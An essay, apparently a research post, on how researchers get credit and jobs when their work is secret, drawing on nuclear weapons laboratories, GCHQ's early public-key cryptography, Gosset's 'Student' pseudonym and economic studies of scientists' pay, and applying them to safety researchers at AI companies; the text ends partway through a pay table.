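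Credit for secret work often depends on an honest manager. A researcher's name stays on a published paper whatever her manager thinks of her, but he often decides who hears about an internal report and who is credited with the idea. If she thinks he has taken credit for her work, she has nobody outside the organization to appeal to. Even an honest manager may leave, and his successor may know nothing about what she did three years ago.

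### The weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories relied on local credit for half a century. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, and Livermore became its rival in the 1950s. Both recruited physicists from leading universities for work whose main results had to stay secret. According to *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000), scientists and managers in the national laboratories adapted by forming a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees.

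Two anthropologists have studied the people who work in nuclear weapons laboratories. Hugh Gusterson, who later wrote about prestige among weapons scientists in *The Death of the Authors of Death* (2003), moved to Livermore in 1987. He had no security clearance and could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria, he said in a talk published by The Singju Post. He relied on long interviews, and each scientist introduced him to others. Laura McNamara spent six years as a researcher inside Los Alamos. She saw more, but she arrived in 1997, after nuclear testing had stopped, so she learned about the testing years from older staff and documents.

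Nuclear weapons designers gained standing mainly through nuclear tests. McNamara's *Representing Time* (2002) explains that a test took between six months and five years to prepare towards the end of the Cold War. Designers proposed a device, engineers and machinists built it, and other physicists chose the instruments that would measure the explosion. The team then lowered the device and instruments into a hole in the Nevada desert and detonated the device. A successful explosion showed the whole community that the people responsible knew what they were doing. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara reports that a senior designer told her his profession had nothing like a bar exam or a medical board because "the important people were tested by nuclear test experience".

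This local credit was unusually reliable, because a manager could not pass off a failed explosion as a success, but it was not shared equally. A complicated test might occupy hundreds of people, including drillers, crane operators and radiochemists, and McNamara doubts that any one person ever understood all of it. The designers were a small group among them, with great influence over what the weapons programme studied next.

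Stories also preserved reputations. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos started a two-year classified course for newcomers, who had to write a peer-reviewed thesis and defend it before experienced designers. The lecturers taught the physics alongside stories of people who had made an apparently hopeless idea work, and of others who had failed embarrassingly. A young designer told McNamara that he was "learning the lore". Stories can motivate people and direct them to useful knowledge, but they favour dramatic achievements and may leave out a careful person who prevented a failure.

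After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the same senior designer wondered who would certify the experts and, later, their replacements. The physicists who measured explosions had been among the most powerful people at Los Alamos, but the laboratory now needed them less. Recruitment fell sharply, and by 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49. McNamara watched one retired scientist add notes to data from a 1980s test because someone without his experience might misread the data. "This is all in my head," he told her. These people had earned their standing, but it depended on the laboratory continuing to need their skills.

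The end of testing hurt local credit, and classified journals could not easily repair the damage. One such journal was the *Journal of Defense Research*, a quarterly containing only classified papers, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored from 1969. In 1984 an official committee recommended closing it, and the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (1985), a group of scientific advisers, for a second opinion. The board reported that reviewers rejected 32% of papers, asked for changes to 48% and accepted only 20% as they were, which shows that secret research can go to competent reviewers who are willing to reject it.

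The argument over the journal was partly about need-to-know rules. The committee thought that most readers worked in a single discipline and had no need for secrets from others. The board replied that a physicist who works on lasers today may work on something else later, and that researchers who can't read about earlier work will repeat it. The board won and the journal survived, but both sides agreed that it should stop issuing unclassified abstracts because their benefit did not justify the risk. The reviewing panel met only once, and its members were defence scientists and engineers, so they were hardly neutral about whether such people should have a journal.

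About 1,200 copies of the journal went out in 1985. Only 3% of them, roughly 36 copies, went to the Energy Department's laboratories, which included Los Alamos and Livermore and had many thousands of staff. Weapons scientists had other classified publications, but this journal can't have made many of them well known to their colleagues.

The journal made few people famous outside the classified community. When the Federation of American Scientists posted the journal's declassified list of contents for its first ten years online, it remarked that most of the authors' names were unfamiliar. The physicist Richard Garwin was one of the exceptions. Most of the papers still appeared to be classified decades later, so even a historian who wanted to credit the authors would have little information to work from.

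American intelligence agencies founded another secret journal in 2013, this time for cybersecurity. According to an official budget document quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, researchers in the field had previously lacked a well-regarded, secure place to publish. The National Security Agency later released the contents pages of the first three volumes but blacked out many of the titles, including one that another government body had already cited in public. Authors who may not reveal a paper's title can't list it among their publications.

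Need-to-know rules can also hide achievements from people in the same laboratory. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore received most of the credit for the hydrogen bomb, which infuriated scientists at Los Alamos, whose tests had helped make it possible. In an open field, they could have pointed to their papers. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, and wrongly concluded that its design was unsafe. The reviewers were competent and came from another institution, as good reviewers should, but they were also rivals of the scientists whose work they were judging.

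Weapons scientists also couldn't count on having honest and interested managers. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, the Livermore physicist Hugh DeWitt said that top managers cared about the power and prestige of their positions. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports that Gusterson blamed poor management and political decisions for what he considered the worst morale in the laboratory's history. He complained that the government no longer counted scientific output when it evaluated the laboratory's managers. Managers who aren't evaluated on scientific output have less reason to notice who is producing good science.

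Even so, the laboratories kept many able people for decades. Gusterson told MIT News (*Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*) that generous funding and relative freedom in their research attracted them, and that many disliked the low pay, grant applications and tenure battles of university life. He also said that they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence, since anyone who left might be unable to show a new employer all that they had done. The laboratories could evidently motivate people without public credit, but had much less success in giving them credit they could take to another employer. However, Gusterson mostly interviewed scientists who had accepted these terms.

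### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

British government cryptographers had to wait more than twenty years to be publicly credited with public-key cryptography, one of the most important ideas in their field. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to share a secret key beforehand. In the simplest form of public-key cryptography, the recipient instead publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key, which decrypts it. Much of the internet's security came to depend on this idea.

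James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and called it "non-secret encryption". Academic researchers in the United States later discovered it independently.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| People can communicate securely without first sharing a secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
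| A practical method using large prime numbers, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974–76 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Cocks's method relied on it being easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. The Aperiodical describes it as essentially the same as RSA, but four years earlier. At the time, the inventors could claim priority only among the few people cleared to read their reports.

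GCHQ revealed the work in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) gives the date as 1 December, but *Going to War over Prime Numbers* says that GCHQ published Ellis's paper on 16 December, as the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. The cryptographer Matt Blaze presented the paper as new in an email to a mailing list that day (*secret history of the development of PK crypto*, 1997).

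The release restored much of the credit. Cocks and Williamson could finally talk about their work, and histories of cryptography now name them alongside Ellis. Blaze thought Ellis's paper was easily the most interesting he had seen for some time. Times Higher Education's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel. His agreement mattered because he had the most to lose and nobody outside GCHQ could fully check the claim. The article called the similarity between the secret and public work astonishing, but only if the papers were "authentic and complete".

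The GCHQ inventors did not get the credit they would have had if they had published in the 1970s. The methods still carry the American names. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman for 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman for 2015, long after the field had learned of GCHQ's work. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes a nomination that credits Diffie with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry", and it mentions that he had not known about the British work. It would be hard to call this unfair, because nobody outside the secret world could build on Cocks's paper as they could on Diffie and Hellman's.

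Credit came too late to help Ellis at all, or to help Cocks much in changing employers. For 24 years Cocks could not tell another employer about his best-known result. By the time he could, he had spent much of his career at the agency, and a job offer that might have changed his life at thirty was worth much less.

Employers also choose when to release secret work to suit themselves. When GCHQ's director gave a speech about encryption at MIT, the agency published two of Ellis's 1970 papers with it. The Aperiodical suspected that he wanted to remind people of GCHQ's credentials. The inventors got some of the attention too, but decades after they had most needed the credit.

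Officials have occasionally thought about fairness to authors. After the Second World War, the Tolman Committee drew up rules for releasing research from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the committee considered whether a failure to give fair credit should count against releasing something, but left credit off its final list of reasons, which were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions and to patents. By 1950, scientists in the atomic energy programme were so frustrated by waiting for clearance that Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, tried to explain the procedure to them.

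The three British cryptographers were also unusually lucky, because GCHQ eventually acknowledged their work and the idea had become famous in the meantime. There may be many similar discoveries that agencies have never released or that would interest nobody now.

### Gosset and the name "Student"

William Gosset, by contrast, could publish his results, but not under his own name. He joined the Guinness brewery in Dublin in October 1899, and MacTutor's *Gosset, William Sealy [pseud. Student]* says that the terms of his appointment forbade it. It adds that all but one of his papers appeared under the pseudonym "Student", by which scientists still know him better than by his own name.

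His most famous paper, which appeared in the statistical journal *Biometrika* in March 1908, dealt with small samples. A brewer who has tested only five batches of hops has a poor idea of how much hops normally vary, so an apparently large difference may be due to chance. Gosset worked out how to allow for this. In the modern version of his test, the statistician calculates

*t* = (*x̄* − *μ*) / (*s*/√*n*),

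where *x̄* is the average of the sample, *μ* is the value expected, *s* measures the variation within the sample and *n* is the number of measurements. With a very large sample, chance alone produces a *t* beyond about 2 in either direction only one time in twenty. With five measurements the figure is about 2.8, so the brewer should demand a bigger difference before changing his supplier. The method is just as useful for testing a drug as for buying hops.

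Accounts differ about why Guinness insisted on a pseudonym. UC Irvine's website says the firm banned all papers after another employee published trade secrets. In this account, Gosset persuaded the firm that his mathematics would not help other brewers, and used a false name to avoid trouble with the rest of the staff. *Tales of Statisticians* says Guinness mainly wanted to hide that it was gaining an advantage from statisticians. The second explanation makes more sense of the pseudonym, because a signed paper would have shown competitors that a brewer was doing advanced statistics, even if they learned nothing about beer.

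Public credit can serve most of its purposes without the author's real name. When William Gosset published as "Student", editors could judge his papers, other scientists could use them, and the journal's date proved that he had the result by then. He could also enjoy seeing people adopt his method. But he lacked a public record connecting the work to him, which he would have needed if he had applied for a job with people who didn't know him.

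He was partly protected even from this. He had spent the academic year 1906–07 studying with Karl Pearson, a leading statistician who edited *Biometrika*, so some of the people whose opinion mattered most knew who Student was. He also stayed at Guinness for the rest of his life, so he never had to test whether his reputation would help him get a job elsewhere.

Some other scientists at the brewery published as "Sophister" and "Mathetes", and Eat This Podcast describes them as essentially unknown today. Their work may have been less important than Gosset's, but a pseudonym gives its owner a reputation only if many people read the papers and somebody eventually reveals the name. An AI researcher whose work appears in a company report with no named authors has the same problem. Everyone can use the result, but she needs another way to prove it was hers.

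### How AI companies differ

Some differences between AI companies and these older employers make the loss of public credit worse. The most important is that AI companies' staff often change jobs. At Los Alamos, thirty-year careers in weapons work were not uncommon, so colleagues had time to learn who was good, and many people never had to persuade another employer. A safety researcher who expects to move in three years has to consider from the start how she will show the next employer what she can do. If all her work in those years is secret, she may have to build her reputation again among people who know nothing about it.

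Competition between AI companies also makes it harder to get credit for a secret result. Academic researchers took up to six years to publish what GCHQ had found, and the British inventors still lost most of the public credit. Rival AI companies work on similar models with similar methods, so one of them may publish the same result within months, and the first researcher then loses priority. However, her employer then has less reason for secrecy, so she may at least be able to discuss the result in an interview instead of waiting for decades. She will look like the second person to have the idea, which is still better for her than having no result to discuss.

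Competition makes it harder to find independent reviewers too. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals, but they worked for the same government, and their staff could hold the same clearances and read some of the same secret papers. A Google researcher can't normally referee a secret Anthropic paper. A company may bring in outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic has promised to do for some heavily redacted risk reports. But those reviewers assess the company's case for safety, and a good review of a report doesn't necessarily show which employee had the best idea in it.

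AI safety also has nothing quite like a nuclear test. Some results are still dramatic, such as when a researcher breaks a safeguard that her colleagues thought was secure. Someone who builds a safeguard that holds has a weaker claim to credit, because it may never have faced a serious attack. If the work isn't published, the credit they get for it depends heavily on what their manager believes would have happened otherwise.

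The problem is less serious for most safety researchers at AI companies than for a weapons designer whose central work was all secret, because the companies publish plenty of safety papers. A researcher can often build a reputation on published work while also doing secret work. A good paper from two years ago gives other employers reason to believe a manager who says the researcher's latest unpublished method is good, though it doesn't prove the claim.

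Informal reputation also spreads more easily between AI companies than it could from Livermore, where scientists could not discuss their frustrations in any detail even with their families. AI researchers meet former colleagues at conferences and parties, and they take their opinions of one another with them when they change companies. Someone who has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic can recommend former colleagues to her new team without revealing any results. Frequent moves therefore help with the credit problem as well as contributing to it, since each person who leaves can vouch for several who stayed.

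It is unclear how well this works, and it probably works best for the people who need it least. When Nicholas Carlini moved from Google to Anthropic, he had a long public record and was well known in his field. A researcher in her first job, on a small team that no one has left, may have done equally good work in secret. If she applies elsewhere, her interviewers may never have met anyone who has seen it.

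## Whether unpublishable work attracts fewer strong researchers

A researcher who expects to have nothing to show for a job may decide not to take it, and the company may never learn why she went elsewhere. If the best researchers are the likeliest to refuse, secrecy weakens the teams that try to make AI systems safe. This argument needs four premises:

1. Researchers value publishing.
2. Stronger researchers value it more than others do.
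3. Employers do not make up for its loss, in pay or in any other way.
4. Safety jobs restrict publishing more than the other jobs open to the same people.

A ban on publishing would weaken the pool of applicants for safety work if researchers value publishing, stronger researchers value it more, and their other job offers would let them publish. If stronger researchers cared no more about publishing than other people, the ban would shrink the pool without making it weaker. If their other offers were just as secretive, they would have no reason to turn down safety work in particular. Economists have tested fairly directly whether researchers value publishing and whether stronger researchers value it more, but mostly on biologists and other scientists considering jobs in ordinary companies.

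### What biologists gave up to publish

A researcher's taste for science is the value she places on publishing, peer recognition and choosing her own research questions, apart from pay. If most researchers have this taste, a company that bans publishing must pay them extra to make up for the ban. Economists call extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, such as danger, a compensating differential.

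This extra pay is hard to measure by comparing salaries at open and secretive firms, because the open firms may employ better scientists. Suppose an able biologist could earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $80,000 at an open one, while a less able biologist could earn $80,000 at the secretive firm or $64,000 at the open one. If the able biologist chooses the open firm and the other chooses the secretive one, both earn $80,000. Comparing their salaries would suggest that scientists give up no pay for permission to publish, although each would earn 20% less at the open firm than at the secretive one.

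Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared several job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability could not explain why one offer was higher than another. He surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, most of them at the end of a postdoctoral fellowship. After he excluded people with only one offer and jobs that involved no research, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers. He had salaries for 123 of the offers, and the average was about $62,000.

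| Offers compared | Pay where the employer allowed publishing |
|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | 3% higher |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower |
| Offers to the same person, adjusting for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects | 21% lower |
| The same, also adjusting for the type of employer | 16% lower |
| Offers to the same person from non-academic employers, adjusting for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects | 13% lower |

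The 3% difference in the first row is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap appears only when the comparison holds ability constant, as in the invented example.

The working paper describes the salary gap both as a 25% discount at firms that allow publishing and as a 25% premium at firms that do not, but these are different amounts. If a secretive firm pays $100,000, a 25% discount means the open firm pays $75,000, which makes the secretive firm's premium 33%. Stern's main estimate was −0.27 in the natural logarithm of salary. Since *e*^−0.27 is about 0.76, the open job paid about $76,000 for every $100,000 at the secretive one. That is a discount of 24% or a premium of 31%, so "25% discount" is the better description.

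The 13% discount is more relevant to a researcher choosing between two companies, but its size is uncertain. Allowing for chance, it could be anything from roughly nothing to about a quarter. Only about 9% of the offers, or around ten, barred publishing, and these were informative only if the same biologist also had an offer that allowed it. A few unusual salaries could have changed the result.

The biologists may also have accepted lower pay to continue their existing research, which employers who encouraged publishing were more likely to allow. When Stern considered these features together, the pay discount for permission to publish fell to about 6%, which he could not distinguish from zero, while jobs that let people continue their research paid about 16% less. A safety researcher who is not allowed to publish but chooses her own projects has lost only part of what these biologists seem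 to have valued.

There is also a reason to think that the pay gap understates their taste for science. A firm that lets its scientists take part in open research may hear about useful discoveries earlier, and it may share some of the resulting profit with them. In Stern's model, the salary at an open firm minus the salary at a secretive one is

*γ*(*φβ* − *α*),

where *γ* is the researcher's ability, *α* is the value she places on openness, *β* is the firm's gain from it and *φ* is the share of that gain that she obtains. If openness is worth $20,000 to her and the firm passes on $5,000 of its gain, the open job pays only $15,000 less.

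The model multiplies everything in the brackets by ability, and so assumes that better researchers value openness more. The reasoning is that a few able scientists win most of the credit for important discoveries, so they lose the most when they cannot compete for it. Stern had little direct evidence for this assumption. He found a modest correlation of 0.24 between how highly employers valued a biologist and whether the biologist accepted a job that allowed publishing. He called the analysis preliminary.

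### Differences between researchers

Researchers differ widely from the average in how much pay they would give up to be able to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would have given up publishing without any extra pay, while others would have refused to give it up for almost any amount.

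An earlier survey, *The Price of Silence* by Sauermann and Roach, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary at which they would accept an industrial research job, varying only what the firm allowed them to publish. Someone who answered $90,000 with publishing and $105,000 without it would be putting a price of $15,000 on publishing. This method shows the whole range of preferences, whereas job offers show only what employers were willing to pay. But the answers were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by saying they would refuse a salary.

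Some respondents even seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A secretive firm that needs only a few recruits can look for such people and pay them nothing extra, even though the average scientist would want a good deal more money to give up publishing. So the pay gap between open and secretive firms can be small even if many scientists care a lot about publishing, because those scientists may be working elsewhere.

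The survey evidence that stronger researchers want more pay to give up publishing is better than Stern's evidence. In the 2014 study, scientists who rated their own ability highly and those who had trained at leading institutions set a higher price on publishing. They also cost more to hire where publishing was allowed. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, wrote that able scientists were no cheaper than others at firms that allowed publishing and more expensive at firms that restricted it. In *The Price of Silence*, the same researchers warned that a firm that saves money by hiring people who care little about publishing may end up with a less able workforce. They thought firms without publishing opportunities were unlikely to recruit top scientists.

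Both measures of ability have weaknesses. People who rate their own ability highly may ask for more of everything, and training at a leading institution partly reflects success at the kind of work that universities reward. Boudou, in a paper on how firms judge scientists, points out that academic and industrial productivity may be poorly aligned. The person who writes the best papers about AI safety is probably good at safety research, but may not be the best at finding a flaw in a safeguard a week before release. A publication ban could therefore drive away people with excellent publication records but harm safety less than those records would lead one to expect.

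People also want to publish for different reasons, and employers can compensate for some of these more easily than others. In the 2014 survey, the price was higher the more people valued peer recognition and contributing to society, and lower the more they valued money. The 2011 paper adds that some scientists publish to move to better-paid jobs. An employer can compensate these scientists by paying them enough to cover the later earnings they would lose. It is harder to compensate someone for losing the feeling that her work has helped people, though a safety researcher may get this feeling from a secret safeguard if she believes it works.

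Scientists who go into industry tend to care less about publishing. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, cite a survey in which graduate students who planned research careers in industry cared significantly less about publishing and independence than those who wanted to stay in universities. Even so, in Sauermann and Stephan's own data on more than 5,000 life and physical scientists, 60% of those in industry had published within a five-year period.

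Scientists who go into industry are not necessarily weaker. Roach and Sauermann (2024), in *Academia or Industry?*, followed more than 3,000 people with STEM doctorates from graduate school into full-time jobs. Their previously stated career preferences, rather than their ability, explained who went into industry instead of a tenure-track university post. Companies can therefore recruit plenty of able people who are fairly relaxed about publishing. The pay gap between universities and companies is also a poor measure of how much scientists value science, since the two employ different people. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) put that gap at 28%, but only 13% after allowing for people's characteristics and their choice of sector.

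### Two hiring pools

Suppose a company offers $400,000 a year for safety research. Ten strong researchers would each accept $360,000 if they could publish. Ten competent but weaker researchers have worse offers elsewhere and would each accept $320,000. If the company bans publishing, they want the following sums on top.

| Extra pay wanted for giving up publishing | Strong researchers | Other researchers |
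|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 3 |
| $60,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 2 | 1 |
| No sum would be enough | 2 | 0 |

If the company allows publishing, all twenty candidates accept, and ten of them are strong researchers. Under a ban, a strong researcher accepts only if she wants no more than $40,000 extra, and four of the ten do. The other candidates accept if they want no more than $80,000 extra, and nine of the ten do. Strong researchers then make up four of the thirteen who accept, or 31%. Most of this drop comes from the higher value strong researchers place on publishing. If they had wanted the same extra sums as the other group, eight of them would still have accepted.

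If the company raised its offer to $460,000, eight strong researchers and all ten of the others would accept. But it would pay an extra $60,000 a year to everyone it hired, including people who never cared about publishing, and two strong researchers would still refuse.

The harm from the ban also depends on how many people the company needs. If it has four posts and can reliably recognise strong researchers, it can fill them all with strong researchers at the original salary. If it has eight, it must raise its offer or take four people from the other group. If it cannot tell the two groups apart, the ban lowers the expected quality of its recruits however few it hires.

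### Apple's change of policy

Apple once concluded that secrecy left it with fewer AI researchers. Bloomberg's *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015) reported that the company's silence put off both leading researchers and promising students. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that really strong people avoid closed environments. Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said that top students choosing a job cared most about being able to keep publishing and take part in the scientific community. Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto called Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015).

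Apple changed its policy the following year. Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, announced at a large AI conference in December 2016 that the company would start publishing. SiliconANGLE reported in *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) that his aim was to attract and retain the best people. The first paper, on learning from simulated images, appeared later that month. Reisinger (2016) also wrote in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that the earlier ban had made it harder for Apple to attract top researchers.

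Academics who publish for a living are biased judges of a company that refuses to publish. But Apple was unusually attached to secrecy and is unlikely to have given up some of it just to please professors. Its managers probably believed they were losing recruits. Nobody has shown how many recruits Apple had lost, or whether it attracted better ones after it became less secretive.

Companies in general may use publications to recruit. In a seminar paper, Ahmad (2022) argued that firms disclose more of their research when scientists are scarce and can bargain for it. He set out to test this with 200 million job advertisements and 1.7 million company publications, treating the sudden rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, as the cause of an unexpected shortage of qualified people. If he is right, Apple's decision is strong evidence about 2016, when AI researchers were scarce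 and other large companies let them publish, but weaker evidence about a time when those companies have become more secretive too.

### What AI companies offer instead

AI companies now compete for researchers with far more money than the employers in the older studies had. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, using publication records linked to American employment data. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. The essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* mentions Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, and cites a 2025 paper that found young, highly cited scholars especially likely to leave universities for industry.

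If a researcher's best offer that allows publishing pays $300,000, and she values publishing as much as Stern's biologists seemed to, she would want 31% more, or about $393,000, to give it up. The extra $93,000 is small compared with what the most sought-after AI researchers receive for moving to industry. But this may underestimate how much she would ask for, because $93,000 matters less to someone who is already rich. Companies also pay partly in equity. If her equity makes her wealthy, she has less need of a public record to get her next job, but she can also afford to turn down work she doesn't like.

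The figures from Akcigit and colleagues show that strong researchers will accept jobs in which they publish less, at least for a great deal of money. They do not show how much it would take to hire someone who cannot publish at all, since the $1.5 million gap concerns industry scientists who do publish. High pay also helps a company recruit from universities, but it does not help the company's safety team recruit from its other teams if researchers there can earn the same for work they can publish.

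Safety researchers have other reasons to work at these companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to join the safety team of a leading AI company, lists access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, able colleagues, and a shorter route from research to the systems that matter. An employee can take a result to her manager, while an outsider has to hope that somebody at the company reads her paper and acts on it. The writer lists the difficulty of publishing as a drawback, but thinks success in such a job means making models safer more than publishing conference papers. A reader replied that people mainly take these jobs for money and status. Money and status can make up for lost publications, and so can belief in the mission, though a researcher who came for the mission may leave if she stops believing in it.

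Carlini's move from Google to Anthropic shows how one strong researcher weighed freedom to publish against other considerations. Funders were interested in a new security non-profit with him, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. Either would probably have left him freer to publish. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence powerful models before their release. He also preferred technical work to advising others, and thought a company job would be easier to leave if it went badly. But publishing still affected his choice between companies. He left Google partly because it was difficult to get papers approved, and more than twenty hours of conversations with people at Anthropic persuaded him that they shared his views on publishing security research.

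His case suggests that strong researchers value publishing, but that other attractions can outweigh restrictions on it. However, few researchers have his bargaining power, and he expected to be able to publish most of his work. Someone whose job is to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons cannot expect any employer to allow that.

### The other jobs open to safety researchers

A safety researcher may have offers from a university, a non-profit, a government institute and a team that trains new models at an AI company. Whether the safety job looks secretive depends on which of these she compares it with.

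Universities and non-profits usually allow more publication than AI companies do, so they are often better places to develop a new theory or criticise companies' decisions. But a researcher cannot simply take an unpublishable project with her, since a university has no unreleased models to study and should not publish dangerous details either. She would face restrictions on that work almost anywhere.

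Safety research at an AI company may be more open than the company's other research, as Carlini expected it to be at Anthropic. Engineers who want to publish would then have a reason to move to a safety team, so the greater secrecy of other research may be drawing some people to safety research.

Other AI jobs in industry may also have become less open since Apple changed its policy. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Together with Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules, this suggests that a researcher who refuses a secret safety job can no longer assume that another AI company will let her publish. However, the share may have fallen because university researchers published more, not because companies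 suppressed papers.

Safety teams also differ in how openly they work. *Reasons for and against* notes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, generally did not discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders. Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team collaborated more widely. Researchers who want to publish can choose a more open team, so the most secret projects may have trouble recruiting even if the company as a whole does not.

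### Whether publications still decide hiring

If safety employers pay little attention to papers, researchers have less to lose by taking a job where they cannot publish. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, conducted in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than any other evidence, including qualifications, interviews and publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

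This weakens the career reason to publish, but only for people who have worked with somebody the next employer trusts. An accepted paper at a leading AI conference still makes an author substantially more likely to move to a top technology company over the next one to three years, and the effect is especially large for students and postdocs. A young researcher may therefore need papers to get her first job at an AI company and depend more on references after that.

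The MATS interviews also suggest that secrecy would affect the recruitment of junior and senior researchers differently. Many talented junior people want to enter the field, but organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them. *Reasons for and against* likewise says that far more people want to join the safety teams at leading AI companies than those teams can hire. Like the invented company with four posts, an employer with hundreds of good junior applicants can lose some of them to a publication ban and still fill its jobs well. Experienced researchers who can set a direction and supervise others are much scarcer and more likely to have other job offers. But they already have reputations, so another paper may do less for their careers.

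A ban on publishing is unlikely to put off many of the engineers who put safety methods into products. MATS distinguishes this work from research on new safety methods. Companies fill many of these jobs from their existing engineers, who know the company's systems and have usually built careers on things other than papers.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how AI safety researchers weigh publishing against pay, access to models or the mission when they choose a job. MATS interviewed employers, who can say what they look for but may not know why somebody never applied. It also surveyed 106 people who had been through its programme about what kind of employer they worked for and whether they had published, but those answers don't show which offers they had turned down or why. *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, an older study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and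 Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closer to the question. CSET asked 254 people with recent American doctorates in AI how important various factors had been in a past job choice. But the survey took place in 2019, when the companies, their pay and their publication rules were very different, and it covered AI researchers in general.

A better study could copy Stern's method and ask safety researchers for the details of every offer they received, including the equity and what they would have been allowed to publish. It would also have to survey strong researchers outside the companies, because data on offers would miss people who never applied because they expected secrecy.

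## Whether it pushes researchers to leave

A safety researcher who accepted the publication rules when she took the job may find them harder to live with after two years of work that nobody outside the organization can read. Her last public paper is getting old, so she has a reason to leave while other employers still remember it. But those employers cannot see her best work, and they may offer her less than she is worth. In theory, secrecy could either push researchers to leave or keep them from leaving.

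### The invisibility hypothesis

The idea that employers can keep talented people by hiding them comes from a theory about discrimination. Milgrom and Oster (1987), in *Job Discrimination, Market Forces, and the Invisibility Hypothesis*, assumed that other employers cannot easily discover disadvantaged workers' skills until those workers are promoted. Promoting such a worker therefore shows rival firms whom to poach, so her employer can make more profit by leaving her in a low-level job. In the theory, disadvantaged workers end up with lower pay and fewer promotions than equally able people with the same education, and they gain less from improving their skills.

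Safety researchers at AI companies are extremely well paid and mostly not disadvantaged in this sense. But publishing shows other employers which researchers are good, roughly as promotion does in Milgrom and Oster's theory. A company that blocks a paper to protect a secret also makes the author harder to poach, whether or not it means to.

Dato, Grunewald and Kräkel (2021), in *Worker visibility and firms' retention policies*, tested a related theory with a small labour market in a laboratory. One participant played a worker's current employer, and two others played rivals who could try to hire the worker away. The rivals could always see promoted workers, but they could see workers in junior jobs in only one of the experiment's two versions. In that version, employers promoted people more readily, and more workers changed employer.

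The higher turnover is weaker evidence than it sounds, since rivals could not poach a worker they could not see. Visibility also told rivals only that a worker existed and what job he had, whereas a paper also shows how good its author is. A more useful finding is that when every worker was visible, rivals who won a bidding contest lost money on average, probably because the highest bidder had often overestimated the worker the most. An AI company that bids for a researcher whose work it cannot read runs the same risk, so a cautious company will bid low.

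Managers sometimes hold people back deliberately. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022) examined personnel records and survey answers from one large firm, where three-quarters of managers reported hoarding talented workers. It found that this deterred workers from applying for other jobs inside the firm. The manager of a safety team faces a similar temptation when he has one gifted researcher and a close deadline for testing a model. Secrecy makes it easier to hold her back, because fewer people know how gifted she is.

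### A two-year example

Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year on a secret safety team, and her company will not raise her pay. She can move to another employer at the start of either of two years, and she wants to earn as much as possible over the two years. The other employer would let her publish. If she moved at the start of the first year, it would pay her $390,000 that year if she already had a good public record, or $340,000 if she had a thin one, and $450,000 the year after. If she first spends a year on secret work, the best offer she can get for the second year is $300,000.

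| Choice | Total pay if well known | Total pay if little known |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | $840,000 | $790,000 |
| Stay for both years | $800,000 | $800,000 |
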